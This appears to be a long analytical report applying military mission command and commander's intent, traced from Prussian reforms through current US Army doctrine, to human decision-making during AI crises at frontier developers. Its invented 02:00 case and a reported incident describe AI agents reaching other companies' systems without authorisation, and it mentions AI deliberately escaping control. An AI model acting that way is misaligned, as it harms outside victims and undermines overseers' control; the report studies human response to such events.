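# Mission command and commander's intent as a model for decentralized decisions in an AI crisis

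## What is mission command, and why might an AI crisis call for it?

Mission command is an approach to command in which superiors set the purpose and the result, and subordinates decide how to achieve them. Armies developed it because battles rarely follow the plan, and the general who wrote the plan is usually not present when it fails. The idea has Prussian roots. According to the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), a manual the Army has since replaced, it has been the Army's preferred style of command since the 1980s.

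Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may face a similar difficulty. An AI system can do damage in the middle of the night, before the people in charge can meet to discuss it. The developer's staff, or government officials, might be able to respond by acting on a purpose that everyone had agreed beforehand. Few authors have explicitly proposed that AI companies adopt mission command. Writers on AI emergencies mostly draw on cybersecurity, stock-exchange halts and bank supervision instead, so the case for using mission command rests largely on inference.

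### Two ways to give an order

The opposite approach is detailed command, in which superiors prescribe the method and subordinates wait for orders when the plan fails. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control*, a 1996 manual that the Corps still lists as current, gives the clearest contrast between the two. Under detailed command, the commander keeps tight control. Information travels up to the one person who may decide and orders travel back down, a process that is slow and works badly once communications are interrupted. Under mission command, the commander exercises looser control and gives short orders, and subordinates coordinate among themselves.

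Another manual, the U.S. Marine Corps's *Warfighting*, gives the example of an officer ordered to control a bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river. Suppose, going beyond the manual's example, that the officer arrives to find the enemy wading across at a ford a mile upstream. Under detailed command, the officer would hold the bridge, report the ford and wait while the enemy escaped. An officer operating under mission command would send troops to the ford and tell headquarters, without waiting for permission.

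The words after "in order to" express the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state (the conditions that should hold when the operation is over). The task can go out of date within minutes, but the intent usually lasts longer, so it can still guide a subordinate who has received no new orders.

No real commander works at either extreme. The U.S. Marine Corps describes a spectrum and accepts detailed control for specific procedural or technical tasks. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) draws a less sharp line between the extremes than the manual it replaced. It describes commanders tightening control when many units must coordinate closely, and identifying "reserved decisions" that they do not delegate. Both qualifications matter for AI because switching off a computer system is a highly procedural task.

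### What counts as an AI crisis

In this report, an AI crisis is a fast-moving event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm and a delayed decision may have serious or irreversible consequences. This definition is broader than those specialists tend to use. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses one from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets a threshold of at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

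Those definitions suit planners, but they are of little use to someone on a night shift who has seen one strange line in a log and cannot know whether it will lead to a catastrophe or is only a routine bug. A definition based on how much harm a delay could do would help that person more, and mission command might reduce delay.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the environment. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) lists the lack of clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response as one gap. In a forum post, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

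Five decisions recur in what follows. The costs in the table are a matter of reasoning and will vary from case to case.

| Decision | What it does | Cost if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Halts the building of a model, along with any practice tasks its agents are doing | Lost computing time and work |
| Cut a model's access to tools | Takes away its means of browsing, running code or sending messages | Interrupted work, usually easy to restore |
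| Withdraw a model | Ends its use by customers | Customers lose a service that some may depend on |
| Warn an outside victim | Lets the victim defend itself | Embarrassment and legal exposure |
| Call the government | Brings in officials who have powers the company lacks | A public response that the company no longer controls |

An engineer can restore a model's tools the next morning, but nobody can take back a warning or a call to the government. Staying silent, though, may harm the victim just as permanently.

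These decisions are mainly about institutional control rather than technical control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines technical control as whether anyone can in fact stop a system, and institutional control as whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A company can have technical control without institutional control. During an incident, the person nominally in charge may also lack effective control, because opacity, speed and delegated autonomy make it harder to intervene, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure. Mission command is a proposal about institutional control, so it cannot fix a faulty off switch.

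### Four reasons leaders fall behind

Leaders can fail to keep up for four reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The U.S. Army's 2019 manual discusses several of them in a single paragraph without separating them. The division into four is this report's synthesis of military doctrine and recent writing on AI, and most of the remedies are inferences.

**Nobody can reach the leaders.** This is the oldest reason for mission command. An American field regulation of 1905, which the U.S. Army reprints, advised against detailed instructions when orders would take a long time to arrive, since the situation might change on the way. Today the executive may be asleep or on a plane. The AI system may also be what cuts off contact. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI failures knock out communications or transport, so that a board or a cabinet cannot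 meet. Exercises do not always test for this. RAND's Day After AGI series simulates a meeting of the most senior U.S. national security officials, so the leaders are already in contact. The remedy is a line of succession, with a second communication channel, a named deputy, and authority that passes down after a fixed time without an answer.

**There are too many decisions.** Even with perfect communications, a commander can be overwhelmed. The U.S. Army holds that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions that combat demands. It quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, on how a commander who keeps intervening adds to his own tasks until he can no longer fulfil them. Another phone line would make this worse. It helps if the leader reserves a short list of decisions and delegates the rest.

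**Leaders may take too long to agree.** Here the leaders are awake and have only one thing to decide, but they need two hours to agree and the harm will be done in one. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that decision-makers should not be negotiating from scratch in a crisis, and recommends drafting agreements in advance. Leaders can likewise settle beforehand what a person on shift may do, so that the person can act within minutes.

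Some events may be too quick even for that. Gruetzemacher notes that certain kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidental failures, such as automated systems interacting too fast for anyone to oversee, he proposes circuit-breakers that trip automatically. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, at a level set in calm conditions. Against an AI system that deliberately tries to escape control, Gruetzemacher instead proposes a planned series of escalating steps, each deliberately authorized. His scheme leaves mission command a limited role, in the minutes and hours between the first automatic response and a decision as drastic as shutting down a national network. Only a machine can react in the first second of a failure, and mission command is a poor basis for a shutdown on that scale.

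**People lower down know more.** According to the U.S. Marine Corps, a report loses detail and is delayed each time someone passes it on. The person who saw the event also has a sense of how reliable the picture is, which the report rarely conveys. One remedy is to let that person decide. Another is to improve the leader's view with what the Marines call a "directed telescope", a trusted observer or a sensor that reports straight to the commander.

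This reason deserves more suspicion than the others, because the person who sees something first may not understand it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but its wider significance became clear only in a July audit. Leaders may also know something the engineer doesn't, such as that another team reported a similar problem an hour earlier. Local knowledge is therefore an argument for delegating decisions that depend on local facts, but a weak argument for delegating others.

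### An invented case: 02:00 on a training run

The following case is invented and recurs in later sections. At 02:00 an on-call engineer at a frontier developer sees that agents in a training run have reached another company's live systems. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or command line.) Stopping the run would lose two weeks of work. The executives who normally make such decisions are 90 minutes away.

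Under detailed command, the engineer reports the problem and waits until 03:30. The agents carry on in the meantime, unless somebody finds a procedure that covers the case.

Under mission command, the engineer would have a statement of intent, adopted by the company before any crisis, that set out purpose, limits and delegated authority. The task that night was to keep the run going, but the purpose presumably did not include breaking into another company's computers. The two conflicted, as they did at the ford, and the engineer would be expected to follow the purpose. That might mean stopping the run, or cutting the agents' network access and leaving other decisions to the executives. It might also mean phoning the other company, which at 02:00 probably did not know anything was wrong.

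Distance is the obvious problem here, but the other reasons could apply too. If the agents are copying data, 90 minutes may be too long even if every executive is on the phone. If six other alarms are sounding, the executives may pick the wrong one to deal with. They will also hear only a summary of the logs, which the engineer can read directly.

### What delegation could gain and what it could cost

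The gain in this case is up to 90 minutes, which could keep an intrusion at the targeted company from becoming a disaster. But the engineer might be wrong. The traffic could be an authorised test that nobody mentioned to the night shift, in which case two weeks of work would be lost for nothing.

Mistakes of this kind add up as more people receive the power to act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twenty engineers may each stop a run, and that each would do so wrongly once in five years. The developer then has about four false stops a year, and if each lasts two weeks, it loses eight weeks of work. The U.S. Marine Corps concedes in *Warfighting* that a decentralized system needs sound judgment at every level, while a centralized one needs, in theory, only one competent person at the top. The U.S. Army tells commanders to consider risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, training and trust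 before they loosen control. In an AI crisis, the first two would probably count against loosening control, as would training if nobody has rehearsed such a crisis.

For any event that the company can foresee, a one-line rule such as "if agents reach an outside system, cut the network" seems to be enough, and the engineer doesn't need an intent. The rule is faster than judgment and easier to audit, and using it agrees with what the Marines accept for procedural tasks. But the engineer would still lack guidance in an event that nobody wrote a rule for. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise put participants through a suspected loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover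 them all. If he is right, the person on shift will at some point face an event that no rule covers and will need something else to guide the decision.

An employee of the company that caused the harm would also be making a choice that affects a stranger's systems and, if the harm spreads, the public. This problem would exist without delegation, because the executives are private individuals too. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. But delegation may push a decision with public consequences further down, to someone whom neither voters nor shareholders could name. Armies partly address this with the rule that a commander may delegate authority but never responsibility. A company would have to decide whether its executives are willing to accept the same rule, and a government would have to decide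 whether that is enough.

The question is which of the five decisions a developer or government should delegate in advance, to whom and within what limits, and which should wait for the people who are 90 minutes away.

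## Where did the idea come from, and did the Prussian army really work this way?

Prussian officers developed mission command over roughly eighty years, between a defeat by Napoleon in 1806 and the infantry regulations of 1888. Its German name, Auftragstaktik, means "mission tactics" and probably dates from the 1890s, when the practice was already decades old. The army did give subordinates unusual freedom, but it did so unevenly, and some generals who used that freedom nearly wrecked the plans they were supposed to serve.

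### The defeat of 1806 and the first reforms

On 14 October 1806, Napoleon's forces crushed the Prussians in the battles of Jena and Auerstedt. *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013) begins with the historian Robert Citino's account of Jena. The French marshal Ney arrived and pushed his corps into the line without orders. He got too far ahead, and neighboring French units had to fight their way up to relieve him. Meanwhile, the Prussian infantry halted within range of the French skirmishers (soldiers who fight spread out, ahead of the main body) and formed its lines as if on parade.

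In 1807, Gerhard von Scharnhorst took charge of a commission to reorganize the army, and August von Gneisenau later continued the work. *A Game of Contexts* (Schuurman, 2019) describes Scharnhorst's reforms. He had already founded an academy for young officers that emphasized critical thinking over knowledge of procedure and was the forerunner of the war academy of 1810. He helped create a permanent Great General Staff of officers trained to plan campaigns and assist commanders. He oversaw the division of the army into corps and divisions that could each carry out a mission independently. Orders also changed, at least in principle, as staff officers learned to state the objective clearly and leave room for initiative.

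In the lowest ranks of the infantry, only skirmishers gained the new freedom, and the rest kept to their drill. An instruction of 1808 created special skirmishers. Under the drill regulations of 1812, a skirmisher was mostly on his own and needed judgment and cunning as well as good aim.

Much of this faded after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. The drill regulations of 1847 were about 100 pages longer than the ones they replaced, and more mechanical. Scharnhorst's pupil Carl von Clausewitz had meanwhile argued in *On War* that chance, error and missing information make war too uncertain for fixed rules, and that theory should train a commander's mind without dictating his decisions. Few officers read him before the 1860s.

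Historians disagree about how much credit the reformers deserve. Vandergriff (2018), in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, traces one process of reform from Scharnhorst to 1888, and Citino sees an unbroken tradition going back to the seventeenth century. According to Stahel's summary in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider thinks the reforms after Jena were only a starting point and the real beginning came in 1858.

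### Teaching officers to decide for themselves

In December 1858 Prince William, the regent of Prussia, issued an order against superiors who intervened too early. He wrote that such officers kept their subordinates from learning independence and never rose above their own last job. He expected generals to "vigorously oppose this evil". The order concerned peacetime training, and its effect depended on whether individual commanders believed in it.

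Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded a corps, wanted officers who would make decisions and take responsibility for them, and he wrote that no other army had gone so far in this direction. He also passed on a story about a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

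War games gave officers a way to practice. Georg Leopold von Reiswitz presented one to the Prussian army in 1812. Two teams sat in separate rooms. An umpire, usually a senior officer, gave each team a situation, some troops and a mission, and the teams replied with written orders. In 1824 Reiswitz's son replaced the board with a map and added dice to represent chance. The game did not catch on at first, and one infantry regiment gave it up after it ended in a drunken brawl.

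Interest in war games revived around 1860. A bibliography that Schuurman tabulates lists no German publications on them in the 1850s, 11 in the 1860s and 31 in the 1870s. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a general staff officer, published a version without dice or results tables. The umpire used his judgment to decide who had won each clash, and discussed the players' choices with them. The umpire set the mission and the players chose how to carry it out, so every game gave them practice in mission command.

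The games also taught officers to think alike, which Leistenschneider calls "a certain homogeneity of thinking". An officer who acts without asking has to guess what his superior would want and what his neighbors will do, and he guesses better if they have all worked through the same problems. Schuurman points out the slight paradox that the more independently officers had to act, the more they needed a shared outlook.

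### Moltke's reasoning

Helmuth von Moltke was chief of the general staff from 1857 to 1888. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, gives the conventional view that Moltke was the first military leader to recognize that one man could no longer direct an army from a central point. Armies had certainly become too large for that. By one estimate that Schuurman cites, the number of soldiers Prussia mobilized in a year rose by 1,500 percent between 1864 and 1871. Railways carried the corps along separate routes, so they came together only for battle, where better rifles forced the infantry to spread out. Schuurman finds that the general staff did not use the telegraph to manage operations in detail, though it might have drawn decisions back to the center.

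Moltke set out his answer in the *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, which covered divisions and larger units. Junior staff officers drafted the text, and he heavily rewrote parts of it, including the chapter on command.

He started from the premise that a staff can calculate how to mobilize an army and where to assemble it, but no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Each major battle produces a new situation, and commanders have to decide again.

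Commanders should therefore not give orders for events further ahead than they can foresee. Moltke advised them to order only what was absolutely necessary, and to make their orders shorter and more general the higher their rank. Each level below then adds the detail it needs. In a hypothetical case, an army commander might tell a corps to protect the army's left flank. The corps commander would pick a ridge to hold, and the division commander would pick the villages along it. If the army commander had named the villages himself, his order would have been useless once the enemy had taken one of them.

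Moltke objected to constant intervention for reasons beyond the overload it causes. In the passage that the U.S. Army quotes, he called its benefit "largely illusory" and said that the commander takes over someone else's task and makes that person less effective. The 1869 instructions also call it very wrong for a subordinate to stand idle when orders cannot reach him.

All of this is an argument against ordering details. It does not imply that a superior should let subordinates choose where they fit in the overall plan. Moltke never accepted that they could, though some of his generals behaved as if he had.

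### What initiative won in 1866 and cost in 1870

The Prussian general staff's favorite example of good initiative came from Königgrätz, where Prussia defeated Austria on 3 July 1866. One Prussian army was to hold the Austrians in front while a second struck their flank. But General von Bonin, whose corps belonged to the second army, waited for his direct superior's orders even though he had permission to set off before they arrived. The orders came between 7:15 and 7:45 in the morning, his leading troops moved at 9:30, and they reached the fighting at 4:30 in the afternoon.

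General Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards had just received an order to take up a defensive position and go no further, but he went when a neighboring division asked for help. He arrived around noon, when the Prussians holding a wood were close to defeat, and the king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. Sonnenberger, who tells the story, discloses that Alvensleben was his ancestor, but the contrast in arrival times is clear regardless.

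Four years later, in the war against France, the same habits produced a much messier result at Spicheren. Moltke again wanted one army to hold the French in front while another, General von Steinmetz's First Army, went round their side. Steinmetz instead took the direct route, which put his men on roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, attributes this to his eagerness for the glory of attacking first.

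On 6 August 1870 one of Steinmetz's divisions, under General von Kameke, found French troops on the heights at Spicheren, just beyond the border. According to the encyclopedia article *Battle of Spicheren*, Kameke mistook a whole corps in a fortified position for the rearguard of a retreating army and ordered an all-out attack. The article puts the corps at some 27,000 men with 90 guns, but cites no source for the figure. Other Prussian commanders marched toward the sound of the guns to support Kameke, so the German force grew as the day went on.

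The Prussians won but suffered heavy casualties. Sonnenberger, citing Moltke's own account, puts them at 6,909, including 234 officers, though that total may be too high. He also reports that the Prussians lost two men for every Frenchman, whereas at Königgrätz the Austrians had lost four for every Prussian. The French stayed on the defensive, but a prompt counterattack in force might have destroyed Kameke's division. Steinmetz's detour had also blocked the Second Army's advance and ruined Moltke's plan to encircle the French near the border.

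Kameke and Steinmetz made different kinds of mistakes. Kameke had a better view of the enemy than anyone at headquarters, but he misread what he saw. Steinmetz knew the plan and had no sudden change in the situation to excuse him. An AI company that delegates authority should expect both kinds of error. An engineer may raise a false alarm, and a manager who has wanted to shut a project down for months may find a reason in the statement of intent.

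Moltke responded by tightening control. He insisted that only the royal headquarters could assign or change the armies' roads, and from 11 August he restricted the First and Second Armies. The Third Army, farther away, kept its freedom. Steinmetz tried to keep his by hiding the location of his headquarters. On 18 August, at Gravelotte, he again attacked too early, before the main attack on the French flank had begun. Sonnenberger calls the First Army's losses an "unnecessary slaughter". Chemins de mémoire's *The Battle of Saint-Privat* puts the forces that day at 285,000 Germans and 125,000 French.

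Assigning the roads was in effect a reserved decision. If one army took another's road, both plans failed, and neither army commander could see the whole map. How a division took a hill affected fewer people, and Moltke left that to his subordinates. It also helps in an AI crisis to ask how many other people a decision affects. An engineer who stops a training run disrupts mainly that run, while one who calls the government may interfere with what others are already doing.

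Moltke criticized the early battles of 1870 soon after the war, but the general staff's historical section left that criticism out when it later published case studies to illustrate his writings. It also passed no judgment on Steinmetz's disobedience at Spicheren. In 1864 Prince Friedrich Karl had attacked a Danish river crossing at Missunde ahead of schedule and been beaten back with fewer than 200 casualties. Moltke had thought a crossing there very difficult, yet the official study praised the prince's enterprising spirit. Sonnenberger concludes that the staff wanted to encourage initiative and spare officers the fear of being judged in hindsight. That may have been sound teaching, but it makes the case studies poor evidence of how well initiative worked.

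### The 1888 regulations and the officers who opposed them

Historians and officers have drawn different lessons from the wars about junior officers' initiative. Leistenschneider finds that some junior officers' initiative made up for their superiors' mistakes. Nelsen (1987), in *Auftragstaktik*, writes that captains and lieutenants often had to make decisions they had not been trained to make, frequently with disastrous results. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of the general staff, was shocked, looking back on 1870, by "the unauthorized action and indiscriminate behaviour of lower commanders".

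A group of officers known as the "normal-tacticians", among them Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted binding standard procedures. They argued that an infantry attack against modern rifles depended on many units bringing their men and fire to bear together, and that it could fail if each captain improvised. They would have allowed individual judgment only within a uniform drill that the whole army had practiced.

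The drill regulations of 1888 officially decided the question against them. Battalion commanders were to give each company a mission, explain how it fitted the battle plan and leave the method to the company commander. They could override a company's platoons only when an obvious mistake threatened to take the battle in the wrong direction. This freedom extended to the lower ranks. Junior leaders had to be ready to exploit an opportunity, and sergeants were responsible for how they used their squads.

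King Wilhelm II added a foreword under which superiors risked forced retirement if they restricted the latitude that the regulations deliberately gave. Mistakes in parade drill were punishable, but if a subordinate misunderstood the part on battle, his superior was to teach him rather than punish him.

Officer education moved in the same direction. Nelsen describes exercises that had no approved solution. Afterward, instructors asked the officer what he had considered and whether his actions fitted his own reading of the situation. They avoided humiliating him because an officer who lost confidence would stop taking responsibility. The army also tried to end hazing in its cadet schools, an effort the historian Jörg Muth connects with the need for independent-minded officers.

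A revised edition in 1906 went further, giving the subordinate a duty to disobey or change an order if events had overtaken it or the superior could not have known the circumstances. He had to report what he had done, and he bore full responsibility for it. The edition treated failing to act as worse than choosing the wrong action, but it also warned against officers who ignored the larger plan or put their own cleverness in place of obedience. By then even supporters of the idea, such as Sigismund von Schlichting, were cautioning that independence must not become an absolute law.

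### The dispute over the legend

Three historians have criticized how later writers treated Auftragstaktik. Leistenschneider says that too many claims about it have no traceable source. Marco Sigg, who studied its use from 1869 to 1945, speaks of "interpretation anarchy". Antulio Echevarria singles out military publications for abusing the term, with some writers treating it as the key to German success and others denying that it ever officially existed.

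Sources disagree even about how old the word Auftragstaktik is. Nelsen, writing in 1987, thought that former German generals had invented it after the Second World War. Schuurman, relying on Leistenschneider's later research, traces it to Boguslawski, who used it as an insult in 1892. Stahel also places its first use in the 1890s, so Nelsen's date is almost certainly wrong.

It is harder to say whether the army followed its published doctrine. Evidence from the opening of the First World War can support almost any answer. In East Prussia, General von François attacked the Russians at the border against orders, without telling his headquarters, and won. A few days later he delayed an attack that his superiors had to demand twice, and the Germans still encircled a Russian army.

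In the west, several German armies had to advance side by side, and their commanders' independence did real damage. Moltke's nephew, the younger Moltke, commanded from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, too far back to coordinate them. On 1 and 2 September 1914 he heard nothing from his First or Second Army. The First Army's commander changed direction on his own, blocking the neighboring army and exposing the whole advance to an attack from Paris. By 9 September the Germans were retreating. Richard Hentsch, a visiting staff officer, played a disputed part in that decision. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* argues that the younger Moltke needed a permanent line to his army commanders, or some other remedy for his inability to direct them.

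Trench warfare then centralized command. Nelsen, who admires the tradition, accepts that commanders on the Western Front issued increasingly detailed orders. So many trained officers had died that less prepared reservists replaced them. He thinks initiative revived from 1916, when the Germans adopted a deep, flexible defense and later new assault tactics that relied on sergeants and small groups. Stahel cites a study by Tony Cowan that suggests mission command instead declined from 1917. Both could be right if sergeants gained freedom while the officers above them lost it.

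Sigg's findings on the Second World War are the hardest to reconcile with the legend. In the three divisions he examined, junior commanders seldom acted independently, partly because they were closely directed by radio and by generals who led from the front. A 1944 training document gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%". The divisions were mostly fighting defensively in Russia, so attacking units may have behaved differently.

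Senior generals, by contrast, took a great deal of freedom and used it to go beyond or against their orders. Sigg blames ambition, rivalry and a habit of overrating what an attack could achieve. Orders "to destroy the enemy" were so broad that they ruled out almost nothing, and according to Stahel, some generals claimed to be following them to justify whatever they preferred to do.

Defenders of the tradition have a partial reply. Nelsen concedes that Auftragstaktik is an artificial label, but he uses it for the regulations, the training and the trust between officers who knew how each other thought, all of which certainly existed. He adds that abandoning an assigned task was always exceptional, and that an officer had to get approval first if he could. On that reading, deviation 5 percent of the time is roughly what the system called for, and Sigg's figure contradicts only the belief that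 officers routinely acted on their own.

Vandergriff defends Auftragstaktik by arguing that it was a culture, so nobody should expect to find it in the wording of orders. He points to the victory of 1940, when the Germans had few advantages in men or weapons and sometimes had fewer of both than the Allies. But one victory can have several causes, and some of his testimony comes from German generals who had reason to praise the system that produced them. His argument also does little to explain why some senior commanders who shared the culture abused it. The defenders make a stronger case about what the army taught than about how consistently the army followed it.

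The U.S. Army's 2019 manual contains several errors about this history. It dates Jena to 1809 and calls the war of 1870 "Franco-Russian", slips that proofreading would have caught. It names Moltke among the reformers who responded to Jena, although by its own dates he was a small child at the time. It also credits him with promulgating Auftragstaktik, a word that Boguslawski probably coined the year after Moltke died. These errors suggest that the Army included the Prussians mainly to give its rules a pedigree, though they don't show that the current rules are bad.

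## What does current US and NATO doctrine tell a subordinate to do?

In its manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0), the U.S. Army tells subordinates to follow their orders until the orders no longer fit the situation. They should then do whatever best serves the commander's intent and report it as soon as they can. The Army attaches several conditions to this rule, and the Air Force adds more.

### How intent entered American doctrine

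Patterson's 1995 monograph *Commander's Intent* traces the concept to the Army's first Field Service Regulations, published in 1905, though officers often date it to the 1982 edition of FM 100-5, the Army's operations manual. The 1905 regulations titled the second paragraph of a field order "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". They followed the work of Eben Swift, a Fort Leavenworth instructor who had studied German military writers and illustrated their ideas with examples from the American Civil War. Swift thought only the commander's staff needed to know his plans for later operations, whereas the Army now wants soldiers two levels down to remember the intent.

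The 1982 manual mentioned intent only in a section on mission orders. Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege had written a full definition for the draft, but nothing like it appeared until the 1986 edition. He based it on the German army's doctrine of the time and had not read Swift, so the Army borrowed the same idea from the Germans twice.

The first edition of ADP 6-0 followed in 2012. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that it caused confusion because the Army was using "mission command" for a philosophy, a function of headquarters and the computer systems that supported both. The 2019 edition brought back "command and control" as the general term for directing forces and kept "mission command" for one approach to it. It also added competence to the six principles that *Understanding mission command* (Sharpe and Creviston, 2015)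 lists for the 2012 edition, and dropped the word "prudent" from the principle on accepting risk.

The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 appears to be current as of December 2026, though the evidence is indirect. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from March, lists no later edition. The Army has since published related guidance, and DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026) presents a doctrine note on splitting large headquarters into smaller ones that are harder to destroy. In October, Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) described a new guide to how the Army fights, built around "multidomain operations". ADP 6-0 uses the older term "unified land operations", so some of its vocabulary is out of date.

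### The seven principles

The U.S. Army bases mission command on seven principles:

- Competence: people learn their jobs through training, schooling and experience. The less competent a unit is, the less freedom its commander should give it.
- Mutual trust: commanders and subordinates learn to rely on each other by working together. Subordinates take more initiative if they expect their commander to support them afterward.
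- Shared understanding: everyone has a common picture of the situation and the purpose, even if they would choose different solutions. The picture goes out of date, so they have to keep talking.
- Commander's intent: a statement of purpose and end state sets the limits within which subordinates may act on their own.
- Mission orders: an order gives the result and leaves out the method, along with anything that standard procedures already cover.
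- Disciplined initiative: subordinates have a duty to act when their orders no longer fit, but only within the intent.
- Risk acceptance: commanders weigh the danger against the likely gain and accept some of it. They should not gamble, which means risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

A company could write an intent and a set of orders in an afternoon, but competence, trust and shared understanding take far longer to build. Even the Army finds this hard. Three of its officers, two of them generals, wrote in 2019 that bureaucracy at its home bases often conflicted with the doctrine, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal.

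### What goes into an intent statement

Commanders may choose their own format for the intent, but the Army suggests three parts. The purpose explains how the operation serves the higher commander's plan, so it is broader than the reason for the unit's own mission. Key tasks are what the whole force must do, such as controlling a piece of ground. They aren't assigned to a particular unit, so if the plan fails, anyone can use them to see what still needs doing. The end state describes the intended condition of the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilians when the operation ends.

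The Army reprints part of a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman, dated 4 April 1864, as a model. Grant's purpose was for all parts of the Union army to work together toward a common center. Sherman's tasks were to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. The passage has no separate end state, though the tasks imply one. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else, which served the whole campaign as well as his own part of it.

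A commander's intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. The commander should write it personally and, if possible, deliver it face to face so that people can ask about anything unclear. Each commander's intent must fit within the intent of the commander two levels up. Suppose an AI company has executives, a head of security, a shift manager and an on-call engineer. The engineer is three levels below the executives, so the executives' intent alone might not be enough. The head of security would have to write a more specific one that fits within it.

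The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) gives an even shorter example. On 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Marshall Webb was on the East Coast with seven helicopters. His superiors sent him to a base in New Jersey and told him to "go help Americans". For a week his crews flew rescue and medical missions to the World Trade Center and the Pentagon without asking headquarters for further guidance. Those three words were enough because almost nothing Webb was likely to do would conflict with them. "Protect the public" would be far less useful to the engineer at 02:00, because it could justify either warning the other company at once or waiting until the facts were clear.

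### When to depart from orders

The Army's rule for departing from orders amounts to four questions. A subordinate would probably meet them in the following order.

A subordinate should carry out orders as long as they fit the situation, even if another method looks better. The Army gives three reasons why orders might stop fitting: the enemy does something unforeseen, a new or more serious threat appears, or an opportunity arises that offers a better chance of success than the original plan.

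If the orders no longer fit the situation, the subordinate decides whether to ask the commander before acting, based mainly on urgency. When time permits, the subordinate should try to tell the commander what has changed and recommend a response, so that the commander can work out what the change means for other units and arrange support. But the Army requires a subordinate to depart from the orders when the commander cannot be reached or there is only a short time to seize an opportunity.

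The action must also further the higher commander's intent. A subordinate may find a better way to do something the commander never wanted done, as Steinmetz did in 1870.

Finally, the subordinate must weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the overall operation. A company that leaves its position to help a neighbor may open a gap that lets the enemy attack a third unit. Whatever the subordinate decides, they should report it as soon as possible.

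Army doctrine also says that subordinates who are unsure whether to contact the commander or act on an opportunity that may soon pass should act, provided the action is within the commander's intent. This rule covers only doubt about whether to ask first, not doubt about what is happening or what the intent allows.

American paratroopers in Sicily faced an easy version of the problem, because the wind had disrupted the plan before they could. On the night of 9–10 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered the 3,400 men far from their drop zones. Small groups tore down communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked enemy positions wherever they landed. Their lack of coordination even helped, since the Germans received reports of attacks from so many places that they estimated the force at up to ten times its real size. The Army took at least part of this story from a popular military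 website, so the details may be unreliable. Disorder would not help an AI company in the same way, because five engineers who responded to one intrusion in five different ways would mostly confuse each other.

### The four questions at 02:00

Unless the traffic is an authorized test, the intrusion in the invented case is a new and serious threat, and the engineer's orders to keep the training run going no longer fit the situation. The Army's rule for doubtful cases does not settle whether the traffic is a test, so the engineer should spend a minute or two checking the test schedule.

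Next, the engineer should phone the executives. If one answers, the engineer describes the problem, recommends cutting the agents' network access and gets a decision. If nobody answers, the engineer has to decide alone.

Cutting the network clearly serves the purpose and disrupts few people. The security team might have been watching the agents to trace what they had reached, so the engineer should save the logs and tell that team. Stopping the whole run also serves the purpose, but it is far more disruptive and may add nothing once the agents are offline. If the cut has worked, the engineer can let the executives decide whether to stop the run.

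Warning the other company is harder to judge. If the agents have left a program running on its computers, cutting their access will not remove it, and the victim may need to act before 03:30. But the company's lawyers may already be in touch with the victim, or the engineer may have misidentified the victim. The engineer could justify calling the victim under the Army's rule if the intent included protecting outsiders and every attempt to reach the executives had failed. The case for acting alone is weakest for calling the government, which affects the most people.

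### When doctrine favors tighter control

The Army expects commanders to delegate more in some situations than in others, and it lists ten considerations for deciding how tightly to control subordinates. Six concern the task: the enemy, the need to synchronize units, limits set by higher headquarters, the level of risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, and the rules on using force. The other four concern the people: their cohesion, training, trust and shared understanding.

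The need for synchronization can change within a single operation. In an air assault, helicopters must arrive at the right place in the right order, so the flight and landing need precise control. Once the soldiers are on the ground, their commander can give them more freedom. A pursuit needs even less control, because a unit that waits for detailed coordination may let the enemy escape.

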